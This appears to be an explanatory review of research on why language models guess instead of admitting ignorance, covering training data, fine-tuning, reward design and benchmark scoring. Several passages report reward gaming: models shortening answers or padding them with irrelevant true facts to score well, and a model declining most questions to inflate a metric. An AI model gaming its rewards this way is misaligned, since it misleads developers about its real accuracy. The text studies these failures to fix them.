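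In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) improved a model's recall by removing facts from its training data. They showed that when the data contain more facts than a model can hold, it stores fewer than its capacity allows, and that the shortfall grows when some facts appear much more often than others. They therefore selected text that contained fewer facts and mentioned them more evenly. A model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training on Wikipedia, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. *PretrainRL* (2026) also traces factual errors to uneven data, but keeps the rare facts and uses preference training during pretraining to make common wrong answers less likely. Removing facts leaves a model with more knowledge overall, but the remaining text doesn't indicate which facts were removed.

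### Where the model's knowledge ends

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model responds to familiar and unfamiliar facts during training. They adapted a method from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which uses biographies of invented people so that a model can learn about them only from its training data. They trained their main model, which had 44 million parameters, on biographies of about 64,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested it on those people and on 16,000 others who were not in the training data.

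The model first learned how common each attribute was, such as the share of people from each city. For a while, its predictions about strangers (people not in its training data) were about as good as those frequencies allowed. Then it began to learn facts about individuals, and its predictions about strangers got worse because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers. On average, it remained less confident about strangers than about people it had learned, which suggests that some hallucinations are detectable. Zucchet and colleagues did not measure abstention.

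So learning some facts made the model overconfident about others, probably because every biography supplied the missing word and training never included a case where the right response was to leave the word out. The text could not have marked the model's own gaps either, because what a model retains becomes clear only after training.

Filtering, repeating or enlarging the training data can leave a model with fewer questions that it cannot answer, but it may still guess at every one that remains.

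Models with the same amount of knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested whether models could correctly describe people, places and other entities, and two open models scored the same.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrong | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 49% | 96% |

(*KGHaluBench* itself uses "hallucination rate" for the figures in the second row.)

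The two models differ in both their data and their later training, so the comparison does not identify the cause, though it does rule out the number of correct answers.

Pretraining data can teach a model to decline if developers include suitable refusals. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes a synthetic corpus based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. In 20% of its factual examples, the target response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The developers added these because a corpus with only confident answers "teaches the model to always answer". The corpus is therefore a direct measure against answering when the model should decline, although it works through pretraining data.

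When asked about the subjects of 600 articles outside the corpus, the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, abstained on 67% of them, compared with 20% of subjects inside the corpus. Its refusals therefore depended partly on what was in its training data, unlike those of a model that only copies how often people decline. But it still answered about a third of the questions on outside subjects, and only 62% of its checkable claims in those answers were correct, compared with 82% for inside subjects. A similar model trained on web text abstained on just 7% of the outside subjects, but 81% of its checkable claims were correct, probably because its training data covered many of them.

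### Could enough data make the errors negligible?

As training data grow, the questions they do not cover might become too rare to matter. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, showing that enough correct training examples can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They were replying to results from the theory of computation, which show that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability.

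Their proof uses a simple program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores the training questions with their answers. It returns the stored answer if a question comes up again, and a blank if the question is new. With enough examples, nearly every question users ask will already be stored.

The proof can require an enormous number of examples, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, its formula requires more than 10³⁰. They expect realistic assumptions about language to reduce this number, but their proof makes none. The program can also check whether a question is in its store, but a neural network has no such list.

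The argument is convincing for a stable set of common questions, such as those about country capitals. An assistant that received only such questions would rarely need to decline.

For other questions, the remaining errors could be hard to catch. Hron and colleagues trained detectors to flag their models' hallucinations. The better the model, the lower the detectors scored on a measure that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their alarms that were right. Part of this drop occurs because better models make fewer errors. A detector that raises alarms at random will be right half the time if half the answers are wrong, but only 5% of the time if 5% are. The result therefore does not prove that larger models' errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers. But a system that withheld every flagged answer would still withhold more correct answers for each error it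 stopped.

Some questions remain open however much data a developer collects. Suzuki and colleagues assume that every question has an acceptable answer, that this answer never changes, and that the training examples are correct. One of their examples is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, for which an acceptable answer is that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. By the same reasoning, the training data would have to pair the question of who will host the 2050 Olympics with the reply that nobody knows yet. The theorem covers such questions only by assuming that someone has already written the appropriate refusal, and the Olympics reply will become wrong as soon as the organisers choose a host. When the owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog, the model lacks the dog's weight, which no document about the drug can supply.

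## What does fine-tuning on correct answers teach a model to do when it does not know?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers teaches a model to answer, whether or not it has the fact in question. Every target response in the training set may be true and the problem remains, because the training objective takes no account of what the model had already learned. For a prompt *x* and a target response *y*, SFT minimises

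loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the target. The formula treats a fact the model can recall the same as one it has not seen in training.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give examples of a question that Google's base model PaLM 2-S could already answer and one that it could not. When they asked "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model's top answer was Ernest Holmes under every prompt they tried. A training step on that question and answer makes the model slightly more likely to give an answer it already favoured, so it mainly learns to state what it can recall. When they asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the recorded answer, Hubbard County. A training step on this pair makes "Hubbard County" more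 likely and other replies, including "I don't know", less likely. The model can lower its loss by memorising the pair, or by learning to answer questions about small places with the name of a county. Either way, training rewards it for asserting something that its earlier learning did not support.

By 2023, John Schulman and others had suggested that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might encourage this kind of hallucination. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how SFT affects facts a model already knows, and another paper examined what a model does with questions it cannot answer.

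### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 responses from PaLM 2-S to each of a large set of factual questions and used them to sort the facts into four categories. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's top answer is right under every prompt, and MaybeKnown if it is right under only some. It is WeaklyKnown if the top answer is always wrong but random sampling sometimes produces the right one, and Unknown if no response is ever right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, each from a single category, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

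| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

(The figures are shares of correct answers. "Stopped early" means that training ended when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes.)

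The model learned Unknown facts slowly, and the damage came as it learned them. In runs that mixed the categories, a simple formula predicted most of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The effect also extended to types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning a general behaviour of producing answers without a basis in what it knows.

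After training on a mixture of half known and half unknown facts, the model never declined a test question. It got 57% wrong when training stopped early and 61% wrong after 50 passes through the data. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined, was therefore 100% both times.

Later experiments confirmed the loss of old facts but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer open models. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed at 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

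Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds train the model to answer questions it could not have answered before, so if the harm came from a learned habit of answering without basis, it should be equal in both cases. With a million new facts, however, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. They attribute the loss to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that fits this account, in which the words of newly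 learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference by saving a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalising later training for moving the model's predictions away from that copy's. The loss of existing knowledge shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. But they counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their experiments do not establish what the model does with a question it could never answer.

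### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model facing an unfamiliar question falls back on the kind of response that its unfamiliar training examples had. If the model cannot work out the right target for each of these examples, it can still reduce its loss with a single "blind guess", a distribution of responses that it uses for all of them. The best blind guess is the distribution *P* that minimises

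−Σ log *P*(*s*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the targets *s*ᵢ of the unfamiliar examples. The minimum is reached when *P* gives each response the same probability as its share of those targets.

Multiple-choice questions show the effect. If the correct options for the unfamiliar examples are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that doesn't know the answers does best by giving each letter a probability of 25%, for an average loss of log 4, or 1.39. If half are B and half are C, splitting the probability between those two letters lowers the loss to log 2, or 0.69. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on each kind of data, keeping the correct options for familiar questions evenly spread in both. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

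The same pattern held on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was fine-tuned with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen examples, and its tendency to decline did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was. The default response therefore depends on which examples have "I don't know" as their target, not just on how many do.

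In a data set of correct answers, "I don't know" is never a target, so the best prediction for a model that knows nothing about a question gives it a probability of zero. A real model may keep some tendency to decline from earlier training, because fine-tuning rarely drives the loss to its minimum, but fine-tuning still pushes it towards guessing in the style of the training answers. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

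Kaplan and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since interference explains how a model loses an answer it had and blind guessing explains what it outputs when it has no answer.

### Losing the habit of declining

Many companies fine-tune a finished chat model, which already declines some questions, on their own facts. In *SEAT* (2025), Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested how this affects the model's tendency to decline. They checked that chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both declined questions about unfamiliar data, then fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts, two synthetic and one covering news from the first half of 2025. They then asked questions that no model should be able to answer, and people judged whether each reply acknowledged the lack of knowledge.

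After ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, both models acknowledged not knowing the answer 0% of the time on all three data sets. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, the share was between 0% and 15%. The Llama model was asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, after its training data ended. The correct answer was Pope Francis. Before fine-tuning, the model said it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for context. After fine-tuning on unrelated synthetic facts, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

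These runs continued until the models reproduced a narrow set of facts almost perfectly, which is harsher than fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks. They still show that a model can completely lose the habit of declining while learning only its assigned facts.

Gentler tests also show a change in self-assessment. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they could answer each question correctly, and compared the probability of "yes" with whether the answer was right. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that this probability is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven models, by 2 to 12 points, but lowered AUROC in six. In the starkest case, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%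 while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Fu and colleagues repaired much of this by separately training the model's judgement of what it can answer, using its own right and wrong answers at successive points in fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered AUROC on new questions from 0.69 to 0.52, and their full method raised it to 0.81. The repaired model still classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer. When they left the judgement unchanged through two further rounds of training on new facts, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, but retraining it each time kept it near 0.80.

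Shen and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead. Their method freezes a random 80% of the parameters. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from how it did before fine-tuning. Since the original model would normally decline to discuss an invented person, the penalty preserves that response. The share of responses in which the models acknowledged not knowing stayed between 95% and 100%. They still recalled about 99% of well-known facts, so they were not simply declining everything. The method targets declining directly, although it needs no written refusals, and it can only preserve a habit the model already has.

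A third group argues that the habit of admitting ignorance is easy to restore because fine-tuning damages only the model's expression of what it does not know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and its honesty dropped sharply. Just 60 training updates on data that included "I don't know" replies reversed most of the drop. A simple classifier that read the fine-tuned model's internal activations could also still separate answerable questions from ones with false premises, even when they had trained it on activations from before fine-tuning.

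The researchers then reset the neurons that seemed to matter most for declining to their earlier values, with small corrections. Across five tests, the average gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions rose from 31 to 43 points, and accuracy on HotpotQA barely fell. On the false-premise test, though, the gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points.

Shen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the internal signal. In their plots of the Llama model's activations, known facts and unfamiliar synthetic ones formed separate groups before fine-tuning and overlapped afterwards. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a trained classifier can find a signal in dimensions that a plot leaves out. Also, the wording of a question often reveals a false premise, but it doesn't reveal whether a name is unfamiliar to the model. Shi and colleagues' evidence is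 therefore stronger for questions that nobody could answer than for facts that a particular model lacks.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

If certain fine-tuning examples weaken abstention, removing them might restore it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by tracing abstention to individual examples in a general fine-tuning set, then comparing three ways of changing those examples.

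They used 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, an open collection of prompts and responses, and four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To rank the examples for each model, they estimated the influence of every example *z* on abstention:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

In this formula, *f* measures how likely the model is to abstain suitably on 300 separate questions, *L*(*z*) is the loss on the example, and *H* is the curvature of the overall training loss. The product −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) estimates how the model's parameters would shift if the example counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in *f*.

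One example that the formula rated helpful is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declines because she is fictional. An example it rated harmful is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response confidently compares them.

Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones that either declined, using one of 80 templates, or expressed willingness to help. They retrained each model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

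Deleting the selected examples or giving them more weight had weak, erratic effects. Neither reliably worked better than making the same change to random examples, and both sometimes moved abstention opposite to the predicted direction. Trying other weights, or selecting half or twice as many examples, did not produce a consistent pattern either. Replacing the responses with refusals worked much better, as each model's abstention recall shows.

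| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting in the other direction lowered recall. The replacements were lines such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request", which contain no answer. The result therefore shows that a willing tone can weaken abstention, but it provides little evidence about the effect of confident false answers.

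The most important result for cleaning fine-tuning data is that deleting examples did not work. Deleting a confident answer to an unanswerable question removes one example that trains the model to answer, but the model still has to respond to such questions, and the remaining examples mostly show it answering. Rewriting the example gives the model another way to respond. Rewriting random examples had only a weak effect, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals must be paired with the right questions. Influence scores are approximate, so deletion might work with a better selection method, but rewriting worked with the same scores.

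Rewriting lowered the share of abstentions that were warranted in every model. In OLMo2-7B, for instance, the share fell from 77% to 68% when the "harmful" examples were rewritten. The gains also came mainly on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the kinds Luo and colleagues had used to rank the examples. On questions that leave out a necessary detail, the selected examples did not consistently work better than random ones. A model that learned to decline the question about the 2050 Olympics might still suggest a dose for the dog without being told its weight.

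The same contrast appeared for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting had a far more consistent effect than deletion or extra weight on how often the model refused harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones.

### Training only on facts the model knows

Developers can prevent much of the damage to a model's existing knowledge by fine-tuning only on facts it already has. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from their mixed sets, long training barely reduced accuracy. With early stopping, the results were almost the same with or without those examples. Meta also matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

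Selecting examples this way takes a lot of computation, however. Gekhman and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S more than 15 million times to sort their questions, and the resulting categories apply only to that model. They note that sorting long responses would require a new way to compare a sampled response with the correct one. A filter can also be too strict. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts answered 60% of MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 70% for a model trained on MaybeKnown facts, so the less certain examples helped the model use knowledge it already had.

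The larger problem is that a filtered data set contains no examples of declining. Every question in it has an answer the model can recall, and every target gives that answer. In Kang and colleagues' terms, the set of unfamiliar examples is empty, so fine-tuning leaves the blind guess undetermined. The model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got 0.6% of Unknown questions right, and its training data contained no examples of responding without an answer. Filtering might do less harm to a chat model's existing habit of abstaining, but neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues measured this.

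Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that filtering discards the examples that could teach a model to express uncertainty. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps those examples. It weights each example by how well the model knows the answer and trains the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge.

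## Do aligned training objectives reward admitting ignorance?

Most aligned training objectives do not reward a model for admitting ignorance. Preference training and tuning for factuality can reduce a model's false claims, but their rewards usually favour a confident answer over a hedged one. When only correct answers earn a reward, any guess scores at least as well as a refusal.

In principle, training with rewards could teach a model to admit ignorance better than pretraining does, since pretraining only teaches it to match its training text. A reward applies to the whole response, so developers can rank an honest "I don't know" above a fluent falsehood, but the outcome depends on what they choose to reward.

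### More correct, or just shorter?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on human rankings of responses. OpenAI's preprint cites that work among the evidence that preference training reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. People ranking responses can often recognise a popular myth, but they are less likely to notice a wrong date in an obscure person's biography.

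Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ranked responses by accuracy without human judges. They sampled ten biographies of each person from a model, split each biography into separate claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies, the one with the larger share of correct claims became the preferred response. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. A second version scored claims without Wikipedia by turning each claim into a question, sampling 20 answers from the model and measuring how often the most common answer came up.

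| Model | Ranking used in training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | None (fine-tuning only) | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama 1 7B | Wikipedia check | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama 1 7B | Model's own confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | None (fine-tuning only) | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | Model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

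(Claims are averages per biography.)

Training with the Wikipedia check led both models to make more true claims and fewer false ones. Human raters confirmed the improvement for Llama 1. Training on the model's own confidence also removed most of the false claims, but the biographies contained fewer true ones too, so part of the gain came from saying less. Tian and colleagues did not measure abstention, and their test could hardly have shown it, because it covered only well-known people with Wikipedia pages.

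Ordinary preference training, which teaches chatbots to follow many kinds of instructions, can also increase the number of false claims they make. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used it to train Llama 2 70B to follow instructions well. The model's biographies became about 22% longer. Correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, but false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

FLAME fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual questions and adds preference pairs ranked by the share of correct claims. The resulting model made 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 false ones, and it followed instructions about as well as the model with ordinary training. This was a clear improvement on ordinary preference training, but the model still made slightly more false claims than it had after ordinary fine-tuning alone. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary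 model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a relatively short one, which is a step towards declining.

Making the preferred responses more accurate can also lead a model to make more false claims. In a smaller experiment, FLAME trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies it had written while consulting documents over ones it had written without help. The preferred biographies contained fewer errors, but the trained model made 34.9 false claims per biography, compared with 20.7 when both the preferred and the rejected biographies had been written without help. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar training examples can teach a model to guess.

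### How factuality rewards treat a refusal

A reward for the share of correct claims has an obvious loophole, because a model can give one safe fact far more easily than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models trained on this reward alone learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a fundamental trade-off between detail and accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore added terms for detail and relevance:

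reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

Here *F* is the number of correct claims and *T* the number of all claims. *B* is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. Across six benchmarks, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more correct claims. (Chen and colleagues call the share of false claims the "hallucination rate".)

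The formula gives a model little reason to admit ignorance. A bare "I don't know" contains no claims, so its first two terms are zero, as they are for an answer with twenty false claims and no true ones. An answer with one true claim and nineteen false ones scores 1/21 on the first term, plus a bonus for detail. A refusal can score higher than an attempted answer only if the judging model prefers it.

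In an early experiment, before they added the relevance term, Chen and colleagues asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about his work and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The reward was high because of the irrelevant facts, not the admission.

Factuality tuning may also fail to carry over to questions with no answer. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), almost every preference-training method made Llama 3 8B more accurate on biographies, the task it had trained on, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of question, including ones with false premises. A model could therefore become better at writing George Orwell's biography and still supply a year if asked when he began "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer", which Mark Twain wrote.

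These gains are uncertain. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce any of the five factuality methods they tried, which included FLAME and Chen and colleagues' method. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested it on four common datasets. Apart from two cases involving long answers, no method significantly improved on the original model.

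The reproduction of FLAME confirmed the gain in accuracy, but the model followed instructions noticeably worse than FLAME's developers had reported. The test of Chen and colleagues' method is weak evidence against it, because the test used only a tenth of the original training steps. It also exposed a flaw in the scoring, which counted some claims irrelevant to the question as correct in 36% of that model's biographies.

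Of the five methods, only KnowRL, which directly rewards abstention, clearly made a model decline more. The model its developers released scored 5.7 on SimpleQA, up from 2.0 for the original model. Amatya and colleagues found that the released model declined most of the questions and that its score rose because the metric excludes declined questions.

### Reward models score hedged answers lower

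The model that predicts people's judgements in preference training, known as a reward model, gives responses *a* and *b* the scores *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), and its predicted probability that people prefer *a* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))

If people even slightly prefer a confident tone, the reward model can learn to score tone as well as content.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They asked for the capitals of various countries and varied the wording of the replies. Plain statements such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's…" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's…" scored −1.86. The formula above converts the gap between the plain and hedged averages into a predicted 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain reply.

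The bias was against expressions of doubt rather than in favour of emphasis. But plain statements also sound confident. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

Some of the bias against hedging comes from people. In the human preference data behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. That difference is much smaller than the gap in the reward model's scores, so training may have amplified a mild human preference. The comparison is rough because the texts also differed in content.

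Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each response that differed only in an added confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the response was bad.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in five reward models, including some of the best available. They argue that a good reward model should rank answers in this order:

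1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one, the reverse of the correct order. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answers, the models' accuracy at identifying them fell by an average of 22.6%.

Developers can reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct answers. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not. Leng and colleagues trained reward models to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses, and the reverse on bad ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, training a Llama 3 model with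 the corrected rewards instead of ordinary ones reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy from 17 points to 12, with about the same accuracy.

A biased reward does not always make the trained model more overconfident. Leng and colleagues state that ordinary preference training worsened calibration, but their results are mixed, since the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on four of six datasets when Llama 3 8B answered directly. All three experiments tested hedged answers rather than outright refusals, so they show that honestly expressing doubt tends to lower the reward, but they don't measure how much preference training changes the rate of abstention.

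### When a guess is worth making

An automatic check that scores only correctness isn't biased by tone, but it gives no credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, and abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

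A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the model should decline. More generally, let *p* be the chance of being right and *L* the penalty for an error. The expected score of an answer is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if this is positive. Rearranging gives

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

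| Penalty (*L*) | Answer only if *p* exceeds (*t*) | Score at *p* = 30% | Score at *p* = 60% | Score at *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Developers can get the same effect without a penalty by giving *t* points for abstaining. A penalty of 3, for example, corresponds to a *t* of 0.75. A model that earns 0.75 points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer again does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

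The same arithmetic applies in training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and answers correctly three times, answers wrongly five times and declines twice.

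| Attempt | Reward minus average, no penalty | Reward minus average, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Declined | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages refusals exactly as much as wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, training encourages refusals, because guesses on this question lose points on average. If there is no penalty and every attempt is wrong or a refusal, all the rewards are zero. Training then changes nothing, and a model that already makes up answers to such questions will keep doing so.

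Another option is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being calibrated. The reward must also favour correct answers because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always gave a wrong answer and said it was 0% confident would be perfectly calibrated.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both correct answers and accurate confidence. One simple reward of this kind gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a chance *p* of being right gets its highest average score, *p*², by stating *p*. Its score therefore rises when it states its confidence accurately and when it is right more often. Someone still has to decide how low the confidence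 must be before the system withholds an answer.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing largely because developers choose data, designs and training methods that do well on popular benchmarks. They examined ten benchmarks from prominent 2025 leaderboards, including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Only WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On its ten-point scale, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair one that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score below an answer that is partly made up.

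A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with the usual prompt and then with an instruction that wrong answers carried no penalty. (The figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI published earlier.)

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Usual | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
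| GPT-5-mini | Usual | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. If each error subtracted 1 point, however, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. When the models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. Its accuracy was lower under the usual prompt because it declined to answer some questions, not because it had less knowledge.

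The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini declined mostly the right questions. With the usual prompt, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so it was right on roughly one in ten of the extra questions. At a penalty of 1, declining them was the better choice.

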